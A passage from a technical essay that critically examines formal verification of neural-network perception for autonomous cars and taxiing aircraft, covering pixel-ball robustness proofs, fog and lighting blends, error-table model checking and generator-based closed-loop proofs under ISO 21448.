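| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 42.3% | 21.8% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 58.8% | 11.0% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 58.1% | 9.5% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network is slightly more accurate at 2/255 than the narrow one, but more than twice as many of its balls remain unresolved. Size alone does not determine how much can be proved, though. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a small object detector, whose task is closer to what a car needs. Those properties required at least one predicted box to still detect the same object.

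### Rotation, brightness and contrast

Pixels on a road rarely change independently. When a cloud covers the sun, the whole image gets darker together. An engineer can describe such changes with two parameters, a contrast factor *c* and a brightness shift *b*:

*x*(*c*, *b*) = 128 + *c*(*x*₀ − 128) + *b*.

The bounds might be 0.9 to 1.1 for *c* and −20 to 20 for *b*. For a given photograph the formula is linear in *c* and *b*, so the engineer can place it in front of the network as an extra layer. Limiting the results to between 0 and 255 takes a few more ReLUs. The verifier then searches over two numbers instead of 12,288.

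If only brightness varies, in whole steps from −20 to 20, a proof has to cover only 41 images. The smallest pixel ball that contains them all holds 41 to the power 12,288 images, and a network could label the 41 correctly but mislabel others in the ball.

Rotation is harder because each pixel's new value depends nonlinearly on the angle. The competition set MetaRoom avoids the problem by computing the lowest and highest value that every pixel takes while a camera turns or moves slightly. The verifier then checks all images within those ranges, which include every real view but also images that the camera movement would not produce. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases, refuted 6 and left one unresolved.

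The movements are tiny, for example a turn of 0.00025 degrees to either side or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. At a distance of 50 metres, such a turn shifts the view by about a fifth of a millimetre. But because only one parameter varies, an engineer can place many small intervals end to end, and 2,000 of them would cover a full degree for one scene. Another set uses a generative network to slant handwritten digits. Several tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting 8.

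Blur can also have a bounded parameter. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies networks against several kinds of blur with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on many random variations of the input. Its guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Pixel balls and the four areas

Every ball is centred on a photograph that somebody has already collected. A scenario with that sign in that light is therefore already known, on the identification reading, before verification starts.

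The response reading is less strict, but it still requires every frame of the scenario to lie in the verified domain, and when the car is moving, the frames leave that domain almost at once. Suppose a sign has a black symbol with brightness 20 on a white background with brightness 220. If the sign shifts by a tenth of a pixel between two video frames, a pixel at the edge of the symbol changes by about 20 steps, which puts the second frame outside even the largest ball in the competition. Most images inside the ball are useless to a road engineer because they contain fine, random-looking patterns that no scene would produce.

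The looser version of the property can also certify a mistake. Of the traffic-sign networks, the one with the smallest input images correctly classifies 81.5% of German test photographs. If it misclassifies a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, a proof could show that it makes the same error on every image in the ball. The stricter version rules this out, but it requires a person to have labelled the photograph. A developer can therefore check millions of unlabelled fleet images and learn only whether the answers are stable, or prove correctness for images that people have already inspected.

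Signs outside the list of classes are a further problem. Eraşcu and Postovan also tested their networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, after removing the 39 Belgian and 43 Chinese classes that had no German match. A network with 43 possible labels has to give one of them to any other kind of sign, and its answer may be stable. The stricter property can't be written down for such a sign, because no available label is correct. This is an insufficiency of specification that a larger radius does not fix.

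### From pixel noise to fog and blur

Even thin fog moves an image outside a small ball. Mixing 10% light grey fog (brightness 220) into a dark pixel (brightness 20) raises the pixel to 40. A ball with a radius of two steps allows only 1% fog for this pixel. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a network proved robust in many balls also classifies foggy images correctly.

Mao and colleagues tested provably robust digit classifiers on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of disturbance that the networks had not seen in training. They measured how much of its ordinary accuracy each network kept on these images. Training for provability generally helped compared with standard training, and it helped a lot on some disturbances. It did not help with brightness, even though the best of these networks had a certified accuracy of about 94% at a radius of 0.3, which allows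 every pixel to change by up to 30% of the full range. Training with a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1 made little difference in most cases. The networks with the highest certified accuracy did not reliably do best on the disturbances, so a developer cannot use certified accuracy to predict how well a network will handle them.

Adversarial training shows a similar pattern. This related method trains a network on the worst images an attack can find in each ball, but provides no proof. According to *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022), such networks perform well on noise but fail on fog and contrast changes. This fits the geometry, since a pixel ball allows each pixel to change separately, as noise does, while fog changes large areas together.

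The proofs also weaken away from the training data. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) notes that certified robustness can drop markedly when test images come from a different domain, with the certified radius shrinking for some images and falling to zero for others. Even an ordinary change of surroundings affects the traffic-sign networks. Counting only classes with German counterparts, the accuracy of the best network falls from 96.5% on German signs to 88.2% on Belgian and 81.5% on Chinese ones. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a study of traffic-sign recognition, concluded that broad guarantees were not yet feasible for inputs that differ significantly from the training data.

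It is unclear how far the digit results apply to a car's camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which introduced a widely used test with simulated fog and blur, found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict results on larger ones. Nearly all the networks with high certified accuracy work on images of about that size. Simulating blur is less of a worry. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested four ways of improving a network, such as pretraining, on 1,000 real blurry photographs, and all four helped there as well as on simulated blur.

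### What counterexamples and sensor noise are worth

Defenders of pixel proofs can point out that a counterexample is an image the network actually misclassifies. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on the image, as the competition's organizers do before they award points. Under ISO 21448, the counterexample is evidence of a performance insufficiency, even if no road scene has yet produced the image.

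A group of failed proofs is more informative than a single one. Mao and colleagues compared six digit networks, each trained with a different method, on 10,000 test images. All six networks lacked a proof on 93 images at a radius of 0.1 and on 452 at 0.3. There would be almost no such images if the networks failed independently, so some images are hard for every method. An engineer who finds such a group among traffic signs can look for what its members share. If most of them show faded or half-shaded signs, the team has a potential triggering condition that it may not have thought of. This would be a gain on the identification reading, although it would come from the failed proofs and from a person looking at the images. The overlap in failures is also a reason not to treat a second provable network as an independent backup.

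The defenders also argue that sensor noise is itself a triggering condition and is present in every frame. Whether a proof covers this noise depends heavily on the radius. Suppose the noise in each of the 12,288 values is independent, with a standard deviation of one brightness step, and the reference image is free of noise. A ball with a radius of 5 steps then contains about 99.3% of the noisy versions. A ball with a radius of 3 steps contains practically none, because about 33 values in a typical frame deviate by more than that. The radius therefore has to be roughly five times the standard deviation, so a radius of 2/255 is enough only for noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.4 steps, which a camera at night can easily exceed.

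A single misclassified image in the ball refutes the property, even if random noise would almost never produce an image like it, so a failed proof does not mean that noise will cause an error. To estimate risk, a developer would learn more by running the network on many noisy copies of the image and counting the errors.

### What moves and what is relabelled

A successful proof of the stricter property mostly strengthens what is known about something already in Area 1. The developer had a photograph that the network classified correctly, and now knows that small pixel changes cannot alter the result. There is a narrow exception on the response reading. If the car is standing still in front of a sign in steady light, sensor noise may be the only thing that varies, and one large enough ball could contain nearly every frame. The scenario could then move from Area 4 to Area 1, if the rest of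 the vehicle responds properly to the sign and tolerates an occasional frame outside the ball. A counterexample moves nothing into Area 2 until somebody traces it to a real hazardous scenario.

Training a network to be provable can also enlarge the set of hazardous scenarios. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network is right on 91.3% of unmodified photographs. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 (64.4%) is right on only 78.8% of them, so ordinary errors rise from 8.7% to 21.2%. An adversarially trained network is right on 88.7%, and strong attacks fail to change its answer on 72.4%. It appears more accurate and more robust than the certified network, but the verifier could not prove that its answer stays the same around any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The loss is much smaller on handwritten digits, where accuracy falls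 from 99.5% to 99.2% at a radius of 0.1. A developer of a traffic-sign network would have to measure this loss before choosing the provable version, because every additional misread sign is a possible new hazard on an undisturbed image.

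## A steering network proved across fog, night and low sun

A straight line from a clear image to a foggy image of the same view contains every mixture of the two, whereas a small pixel ball around the clear image contains almost no fog. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used such lines to verify networks that steer a car. Each network turns camera pixels directly into a steering command, so a proof about its output is closer to the vehicle's behaviour than a proof about how a network labels a sign. They also drove every network in simulation, so the proofs can be compared with what the car did.

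### Four networks and two roads

The car is a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It drives a highway loop in both directions and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. All measurements exclude the arterial road's two intersections. The network uses images from one forward camera to issue a steering command five times a second, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph.

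Each road has a clear-trained network, which learned only in clear conditions, and a mixed-trained network, which also learned in fog, night and low sun. Larger networks take more computation to verify, so Ghalan and colleagues first trained a large "teacher" network and then trained smaller "students" to imitate it. This worked well on the highway, where the smallest student has 5,152 ReLU neurons. The arterial needed larger input images, and its mixed-trained student has 101,888 neurons, almost as many as the teacher's roughly 107,000.

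The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has 0.668 metres (2.19 feet) to spare on each side. A lap fails if the car's centre strays further than that from the centre of the lane.

### The line between two images

For each position of the camera, called a pose, the simulator renders one clear image and one image in the disturbed condition. The verified images are the blends of the two:

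*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_condition − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

A pixel with brightness 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in fog has brightness 0.4 at *s* = 0.5. All pixels change together with *s*, so the verifier has one unknown number per pose.

The idea has precedents. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) represented changes such as brightness and contrast as extra layers in the network. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) blended traffic-sign images with a single fog colour. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) treated points on the line between a clear image of a handwritten digit and its fogged copy as different amounts of fog. Ghalan and colleagues generate the disturbed image at the end of the line with a simulator instead of a formula.

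Testing the two ends of a line isn't enough, because a network's output can rise and fall in between. Suppose the steering error at one pose, as a multiple of the largest error allowed, is 3*s* − 5 × max(0, *s* − 0.4). The error is zero in clear conditions and in full fog, but reaches 1.2 at *s* = 0.4. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found similar behavior in a real network for aircraft collision avoidance, where a stretch of "strong left" advice lay in the middle of a line that was otherwise "weak left". Sampling points along the line had missed it.

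A verifier that tracks only ranges would bound the error in this example at 3. Cutting the line into four pieces lowers the bound to 1.75, and sixteen pieces lower it to about 1.31. Ghalan and colleagues use CROWN, a tighter form of bound propagation, but cutting still helps. With four pieces, the bound for one of their test cases was 7% above the limit. They chose sixteen pieces per pose.

### How much steering error the lane allows

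A constant steering error Δδ makes the car's heading drift steadily, so its sideways displacement *y* grows with the square of the time *T* that the error lasts:

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ / (2*L*).

Here *v* is the speed, 8.94 metres per second, and *L* is the wheelbase, 3.005 metres. Ghalan and colleagues set *T* to 1.85 seconds. A steering error of about 0.84 degrees then uses up the whole 0.668 metres. This angle is the tolerance, and the steering errors below are given as multiples of it.

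At each pose, the verifier bounds the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and its steering on the clear one, then averages the differences over the whole road. A network is certified for a condition if the average stays between −1 and 1 for every choice of strengths, which can vary from pose to pose. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the single worst frame, but a brief error in one direction often has little effect on the car's path, so this test rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two test cases in the wrong order.

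The arterial has 133 poses, so ten strengths at each would give 10 to the power 133 combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues call impossible to drive and impossible to sample. They are right about driving, but a tester wouldn't need to sample every combination to find the worst one. Because the result is an average over the poses, the worst combination is the worst strength at each pose, which a tester could find by running the network on 1,330 blended images. The proof's advantage over this test is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

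### Certificates and driven laps

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre, in feet, and whether the verifier certified the case.

| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.91, certified | 1.32, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.39, certified | 0.37, certified | 0.85, certified | 0.54, certified |
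| Arterial, clear-trained | 1.37, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 1.30, certified | 1.95, not certified | 1.00, not certified | 2.19, certified |

The four certificates in the "clear" column are vacuous, as Ghalan and colleagues state. Error is measured against the clear image, so it is zero there by construction. A network that steered off the road in good weather would receive the same certificates.

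Of the remaining twelve cases, five were certified, and the car stayed in its lane in all of them. It left its lane in five of the seven uncertified cases. The two uncertified cases where it stayed in its lane were both the mixed-trained network on the arterial, one in fog and one at night.

The margins are less reassuring. On the arterial, the mixed-trained network was certified in low sun, where it strayed 2.19 feet and used its entire budget, but not at night, where it strayed only 1.00 foot. This is partly because the certificate limits how much a disturbance changes the steering, while the tolerance assumes the car starts in the centre of its lane. On a clear lap this network already strays 1.30 feet. At that point only 0.89 feet, or 41% of the budget, remains, so a much smaller disturbance than the tolerance allows could push the car out of its lane.

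### Failures at intermediate strengths

The main finding is about the network trained in clear conditions, on the arterial. Ghalan and colleagues searched for the single strength that gives the largest average error when applied to the whole road.

| Condition | Error at full strength | Largest error at any single strength | Strength where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
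| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

A check only at full strength would have passed both cases, although the network left its lane on every attempted lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the proof found a failure that lay between the test cases.

The numbers don't support this explanation. The laps were driven at full strength, so a large error in fog at strength 0.41 can't be why the car left the lane. At full strength, the average error was within the tolerance, and the car still failed. The same seems to have happened to the clear-trained highway network in low sun, where only a mixture of strengths along the road exceeded the tolerance. If so, the criterion missed three of the five driven failures at full strength. The verdicts match the laps in these cases because the verifier also checked other strengths.

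The predicted failures at 0.41 and 0.60 may still be real, but nobody has tested them by driving, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work. Confirming them would tell a developer little, because this network had already failed in full fog and full low sun, so nobody would approve it for either condition. An intermediate failure would matter much more in a network that passes at full strength, but Ghalan and colleagues found no single strength that makes such a network fail.

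It's hard to tell how common failures hidden at intermediate strengths are. The worst single strength was well away from full strength in four of the six disturbed cases on the arterial, but in none of the six on the highway. Paterson and colleagues compared testing with formal verification on 30 speed-sign images. Both methods gave the same critical haze level for every image, so testing had not missed an earlier failure.

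Testing intermediate strengths is also useful when the damage only increases with strength. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, the thinnest fog tested accounted for about a third of the total loss in detection performance. Tests only in clear air and heavy fog would have shown that the detector fails in fog, but not how much performance it loses in thin fog.

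### Fog that changes every few metres

The mixed-trained arterial network has the opposite pattern. No single strength pushes its average error outside the tolerance in fog or at night, but when each pose can have its own strength, the average reaches 1.179 in fog and −1.210 at night.

A road with two poses shows how this can happen. At the first pose, the error is 1.5 at strength 0.3 and zero at 0.8. At the second, it is zero at 0.3 and 1.5 at 0.8. Applying either strength to both poses gives an average error of 0.75, while choosing the worse strength at each pose gives an average of 1.5.

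Ghalan and colleagues found actual lists of strengths that produce the excessive averages, so loose bounds did not cause these results. No sound verifier could certify the network against this set. However, the set includes more than CARLA can render, because the simulator applies each condition uniformly along the road.

Real fog often comes in patches, and street lamps make the light at night uneven. The poses are about 14 metres apart, so visibility could plausibly change noticeably between them, but it's much less plausible that it would change each time to exactly the strength that pushes the steering in the same direction. Limiting how much the strength may differ between neighbouring poses would make the set more realistic. Without such a limit, the result shows that changing visibility should be tested, but gives little idea of the risk.

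Fog on this road is a concern for independent reasons. In fog, the mixed-trained network used 1.95 feet of its 2.19-foot limit. Ghalan and colleagues also trained sixteen other mixed-trained students and tested their driving against a stricter limit. None passed, and every one that got as far as the fog test failed it.

### What averaging gives up

Averaging over the whole road makes the verdicts match the driven laps better, but it weakens what a certificate guarantees. If the steering error on the arterial were ten times the tolerance at five neighbouring poses and zero everywhere else, the average would be 50/133, or 0.38, of the tolerance, and the network would be certified. Yet on those 57 metres, the car would use up its lane budget in about 0.6 seconds unless it corrected itself. Errors to the left on one part of the road can also cancel errors to the right on another.

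An average over a few seconds would fit the derivation better, since the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. But the verifier checks only every eighth control step, which at this speed is one pose every 1.6 seconds. A window of 1.85 seconds would contain only one or two poses, so averaging over it would be nearly the same as the worst-frame test that Ghalan and colleagues rejected. They would need to verify some of the frames in between, which the current proofs don't cover.

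The proofs also don't account for the car drifting. Once a disturbance has pushed the car half a metre to one side, the camera may be in a pose that wasn't verified, and the network might steer the car back or make the error worse. This could explain how a car leaves its lane in a condition where the average error is only 0.37.

### A reaction time fitted to driven laps

The 1.85 seconds represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted this value to the steering error at which highway laps began to fail, which partly explains why the proofs agree with those laps. But they report that every highway verdict stays the same across a range of values whose largest is 1.7 times its smallest. The range includes 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a human driver needs to react to a surprise.

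They applied the same value to the arterial without refitting it, which makes the arterial the fairer test. The results there are more sensitive. Each error, as a multiple of the tolerance, grows with the square of the assumed time, so it's easy to recalculate them for 1.5 seconds:

| Arterial case | Error at 1.85 s | Error at 1.5 s | Time at which the error equals the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
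| Clear-trained, fog at strength 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 1.84 s |
| Clear-trained, low sun at strength 0.60 | 1.87 | 1.23 | 1.35 s |
| Mixed-trained, fog varying by pose | 1.179 | 0.78 | 1.70 s |
| Mixed-trained, night varying by pose | 1.210 | 0.80 | 1.68 s |

The predicted fog failure disappears if the assumed error duration is a hundredth of a second shorter, and at 1.5 seconds only the low-sun failure remains. If errors last 3.7 seconds on some stretch of road, the tolerance there is only a quarter as large, and a certified network might still let the car leave the lane. The bound on the network's output is mathematically proven, but whether it keeps the car in the lane depends on a duration measured in a simulator at one speed.

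### Fog formulas, rain and blended images

Ghalan and colleagues tried an analytic fog model, the Koschmieder model, before they turned to rendered images. In this model, fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a single number sets its density. The formula reproduced CARLA's fog quite well in the part of the image that shows the road, with an R² of 0.848. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they abandoned the model. Their analytic models of night failed for the same reason.

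Real photographs didn't work either. The ACDC dataset pairs adverse and clear views of the same places, but the views come from separate drives, so the camera position changes along with the weather. Rain was also dropped, because CARLA renders it with a random element that changes over time, which a line between two fixed images cannot represent.

The rendered images determine only the ends of each line. The points in between are blends, and a half-strength blend is not the same as thinner fog. Suppose full fog lets through half of the light from an object 20 metres away. The table uses the Koschmieder model to compare a half-strength blend with a thinner fog that matches it at that distance.

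| Distance | Full fog | Half-strength blend | Thinner fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 40 m | 25% | 63% | 56% |
| 80 m | 6% | 53% | 32% |

The blend leaves distant lane markings much too visible. In the low-sun case, the terrain shades the whole arterial at full strength, and a half-strength blend shades all of it half as much. A slightly higher sun would probably light part of the road instead, leaving a shadow edge across it that a network might mistake for a lane marking.

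These differences might not affect the steering, but the rejected fog formula suggests they could. Ghalan and colleagues required the formula to produce the same reaction as rendered fog, but they don't report the same check for the blends. That check should be possible with *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset made with CARLA that includes fog at three calibrated densities. Its documentation says results need validation on real measurements before being applied to real fog, and the certificates need the same validation.

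Each line also contains only one disturbance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested the perception of an altered stop sign in fog of 71% density with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. That combination lies on neither the fog line nor the low-sun line, so certificates for both lines would not cover it.

### Which scenarios became known

Fog, night and low sun were already identified as conditions before anyone ran the verifier. ISO 21448 lists weather as a source of hazardous events. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of ISO 34503, a standard vocabulary for operating conditions that includes fog and light rain. If a scenario counts as known once someone has identified it, all three conditions were known scenarios, and rain is still a known scenario without a proof.

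The five informative certificates therefore add evidence about known conditions, in which the networks had already driven at full strength without leaving the lane. On the response reading, the certificates also give information about the intermediate strengths, which nobody had driven. This isn't enough to move those scenarios to Area 1, because the verified property has to rule out hazardous behaviour, and cars left their lane in conditions where the average error was within the tolerance.

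The searches inside the uncertified cases produced more new information. They identified fog at strength 0.41 and low sun at 0.60 as specific conditions to test. Whether these count as newly identified depends on how finely a developer divides up conditions such as fog. They remain potential triggering conditions until somebody renders a comparable scene and tests the network's driving in it. A failure there would put them in Area 2, with the full-strength conditions where the same network already fails.

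Changing visibility is the better example of a discovery. The mixed-trained network had passed all four conditions in the test plan, but each condition was uniform along the road. The failed certificates pointed to a kind of scenario missing from the plan. ISO notes in its consultation draft that an insufficiency of specification can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. If the network leaves its lane in patchy fog, a requirement that mentions only uniform fog has such an insufficiency, and a researcher could have found it before any driver did by asking why the proof failed.

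## Aircraft taxiing and driving proofs that rest on a model of the camera

The blended fog, night and low-sun images showed the road from fixed camera positions, so those proofs could not cover a car that had started to drift. A closed-loop proof covers a repeated cycle in which the camera takes an image, the network turns it into a position estimate or a command, the vehicle moves, and its new position determines the next image. To prove that an aircraft never leaves the runway, a verifier has to calculate every position the aircraft could reach after each cycle, from every starting position in a declared set.

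Equations describe how the vehicle moves, and a neural network is a long formula, but no formula gives the pixel values that a camera will record at a given position. Researchers have therefore either replaced the camera and the network with a single table of measured error probabilities, or trained a second network to imitate the camera and included it in the proof.

### Error tables for bright and dark taxiways

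TaxiNet is a neural network from Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates from a colour image how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and used its error rates as probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images by lighting and built a separate table of error rates for each group. TaxiNet put the heading in the right range on 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

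The analysis starts by dividing the aircraft's possible states into 15 boxes, from five ranges of distance and three of heading. For lighting condition *e*, the probability that TaxiNet reports box *y* when the aircraft is in box *s* is

α(*y* | *s*, *e*) = (images from *s* reported as *y*) / (all images from *s*).

The controller and the aircraft's motion follow fixed rules, so each report leads to a single next box. Adding up the probabilities of all reports that lead to the same box gives the chance of moving there. Being more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off counts as an error, and the aircraft cannot recover from an error in the model. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of an error within 20 steps from each box. This calculation doesn't use the images, so the size of the network doesn't affect it.

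Watson and colleagues joined two 20-step stretches and calculated the highest error probability over all starting distributions that put at least 90% of the probability on a given start.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Start centred and straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
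| One table for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

Most of the 3.0% comes from the other 10% of the weight. The far-right column shows that some start has an error probability of at least 21.5%, and a tenth of that is already 2.15%. The error probability from a centred, straight start must therefore be below 1% in bright light, compared with about 50% in the dark. On dark images with the aircraft centred and straight, TaxiNet got the box right 499 times but reported the aircraft as turned to one side 621 times.

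Watson and colleagues say the absolute values should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the model is so coarse. The difference between the rows is more useful. A single table for all images gives 30.7%, which doesn't show how differently the system behaves in the two kinds of light.

The paper also derives a bound for bright and dark stretches in any order. If the starting distribution meets a stated condition, the error probability over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)^*k*. The bound is 31% for one stretch and 97% for ten, so it soon stops being useful. It applies only to the two measured conditions and doesn't cover sequences that include a third, such as snow.

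The model also draws the error at each step independently, even though consecutive images are similar. If five misreadings in a row would push the aircraft off the taxiway, and each has a probability of 10%, the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 for all five. But if a shadow that stays in view causes the misreadings, the true probability could be close to 1 in 10.

### From a finite sample to a guarantee

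In the heading table of Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2,101 images show the aircraft turned to the same side. TaxiNet never reported any of them as turned to the other side, so the estimated probability of this mistake is zero. The true probability could be higher, but with 95% confidence it is at most *p*, where (1 − *p*)^2,101 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.14%.

Suppose the mistake always sends the aircraft off the taxiway, and the aircraft spends 40 steps in that state. With the estimate of zero, the failure probability in the final guarantee is zero. With the upper limit, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0014)^40, or about 5.5%. To lower this to 0.1%, the developer would need about 120,000 images of that state with no such mistake.

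Păsăreanu and colleagues experimented with confidence intervals that carry this uncertainty through to the final result. Watson and colleagues used the measured shares directly, which matters most where they report a probability of zero. In their other case study, a model racing car with a laser distance sensor, they proved an error probability of zero for any number of straight track segments, given a suitable start. The test data had 1,000 simulated readings per state. A mistake that occurs once in 5,000 readings would probably be missing from the data, and its probability in the proof would then be zero.

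### An image generator in front of the controller

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, kept the controller network in the proof and replaced only the camera, using an image generator trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a runway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers, which are meant to capture other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes only these four numbers as input, and a verifier can bound its output.

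The proof divides all positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over every image the generator can produce there. The equations of motion then give the cells that the aircraft could reach next. A starting cell is safe if no sequence of these moves leads off the runway. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre within a few seconds, as long as the camera produces only images that the generator can produce.

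The proof required severe simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two of them: grey images of 8 by 16 pixels instead of colour images of 200 by 360, and a smaller network that imitated the original generator.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to two steering networks on a simulated single-lane track. They trained one network to compress each 80-by-64-pixel image into eight numbers, and a decoder to rebuild the image from them. The decoder served as the generator. They checked each property over a region of the eight-dimensional space formed by these numbers, around the training images that call for a certain kind of steering. One property requires the network never to steer right on images of left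 turns. Another requires a steering value between 0.1 and 0.4 where that is the expected range.

Both networks satisfied all five properties on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. With changed brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. In the most serious failure, the larger network no longer met the requirement to steer to the correct side in one of the two directions when brightness could vary between 50% and 150%.

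These proofs cover only single images. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the vehicle's motion to future work, so they have not shown that the car stays in its lane. A network that barely turns the wheel in a sharp left bend would still satisfy the left-turn property. The regions also use only samples within two standard deviations of the average, plus a small margin, which leaves out the most unusual images. It is also unclear how the paper identifies left turns, because the text describes labels from the simulator's autopilot but the formula selects images by the controller's own output. If the formula is right, a proof can show that the steering is consistent but can't show that it is correct.

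### Braking for an obstacle

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, closed the loop for a simulated car that must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these starting states into 10,000 cells and followed each for up to 11.9 seconds. Their new generator has one extra input with a physical meaning, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

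| Generator | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New generator, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. The best earlier method had left 3,868 cells unresolved for the grey images, so progress is rapid.

Most of the failures have little to do with the camera. At full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs *v*²/15.86 metres to stop from speed *v*. In about 32% of the starting states, the obstacle is closer than that, and no controller could avoid it. A cell also counts as failed if any start within it fails. This leaves at most a few hundred cells in which a better network might have helped.

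For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with a simpler one, because the original was too slow to verify. In a comparison limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. The original's average distance error was 0.17 metres, against 0.38 for the simpler network. A developer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

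Researchers disagree about whether a generator should have extra inputs. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed them, so their generator produces exactly one image for each vehicle state. They argue that extra inputs without a physical meaning make the verifier consider many images that no camera would produce. On their four test systems, removing the extra inputs and training the generator to reproduce the controller's responses gave bounds between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. However, the resulting model contains no change in lighting or weather, and they acknowledge that large lighting variations may be a problem. A physical input such as sun height seems the better compromise, because an engineer can compare its range with the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive.

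### Where the unknown scenarios go

The verified domain is the set of images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues note that their generator is unlikely to reproduce even its own training images exactly. Strictly speaking, real camera images therefore lie outside the domain, and the proof moves no scenarios from Area 4 to Area 1. To claim that it does, a developer has to argue that the generated images are close enough to real ones for the controller to respond to both in nearly the same way.

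On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the new generator of Akinwande and colleagues has a typical error of about 30 steps per colour value in the driving scene. For the runway, the best figure is 8 steps. To cover the error in the driving scene, a pixel ball around every generated image would need a radius of at least 30 steps, while the proofs for colour photographs used radii of 1 to 8. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera.

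Closeness to recorded images is also weak evidence about conditions that nobody recorded. All the runway images came from the same 200 metres of one simulated runway. If the next 200 metres have fresh tyre marks or a patch of snow, no setting of the generator's inputs will produce them. Katz and colleagues measure how well their generator covers the possible images by finding the closest generated image to each training image. The generator's failure to produce the snow patch cannot lower that score, because no training image contains the patch.

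An error table has the advantage of coming from the camera's own images. If 3% of them contain reflections that nobody has noticed, the resulting mistakes are still counted. A table based on a random sample of normal operation therefore includes some unidentified scenarios at roughly their natural rate, unlike a generator with a fixed list of inputs. This makes it closer to the test driving in Clause 11 than to a proof about known conditions. But the result is a probability of failure, so it doesn't show that any particular scenario is safe. It also depends on the sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent and representative, and that the mix of conditions doesn't change.

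### Checking the error table in a new environment

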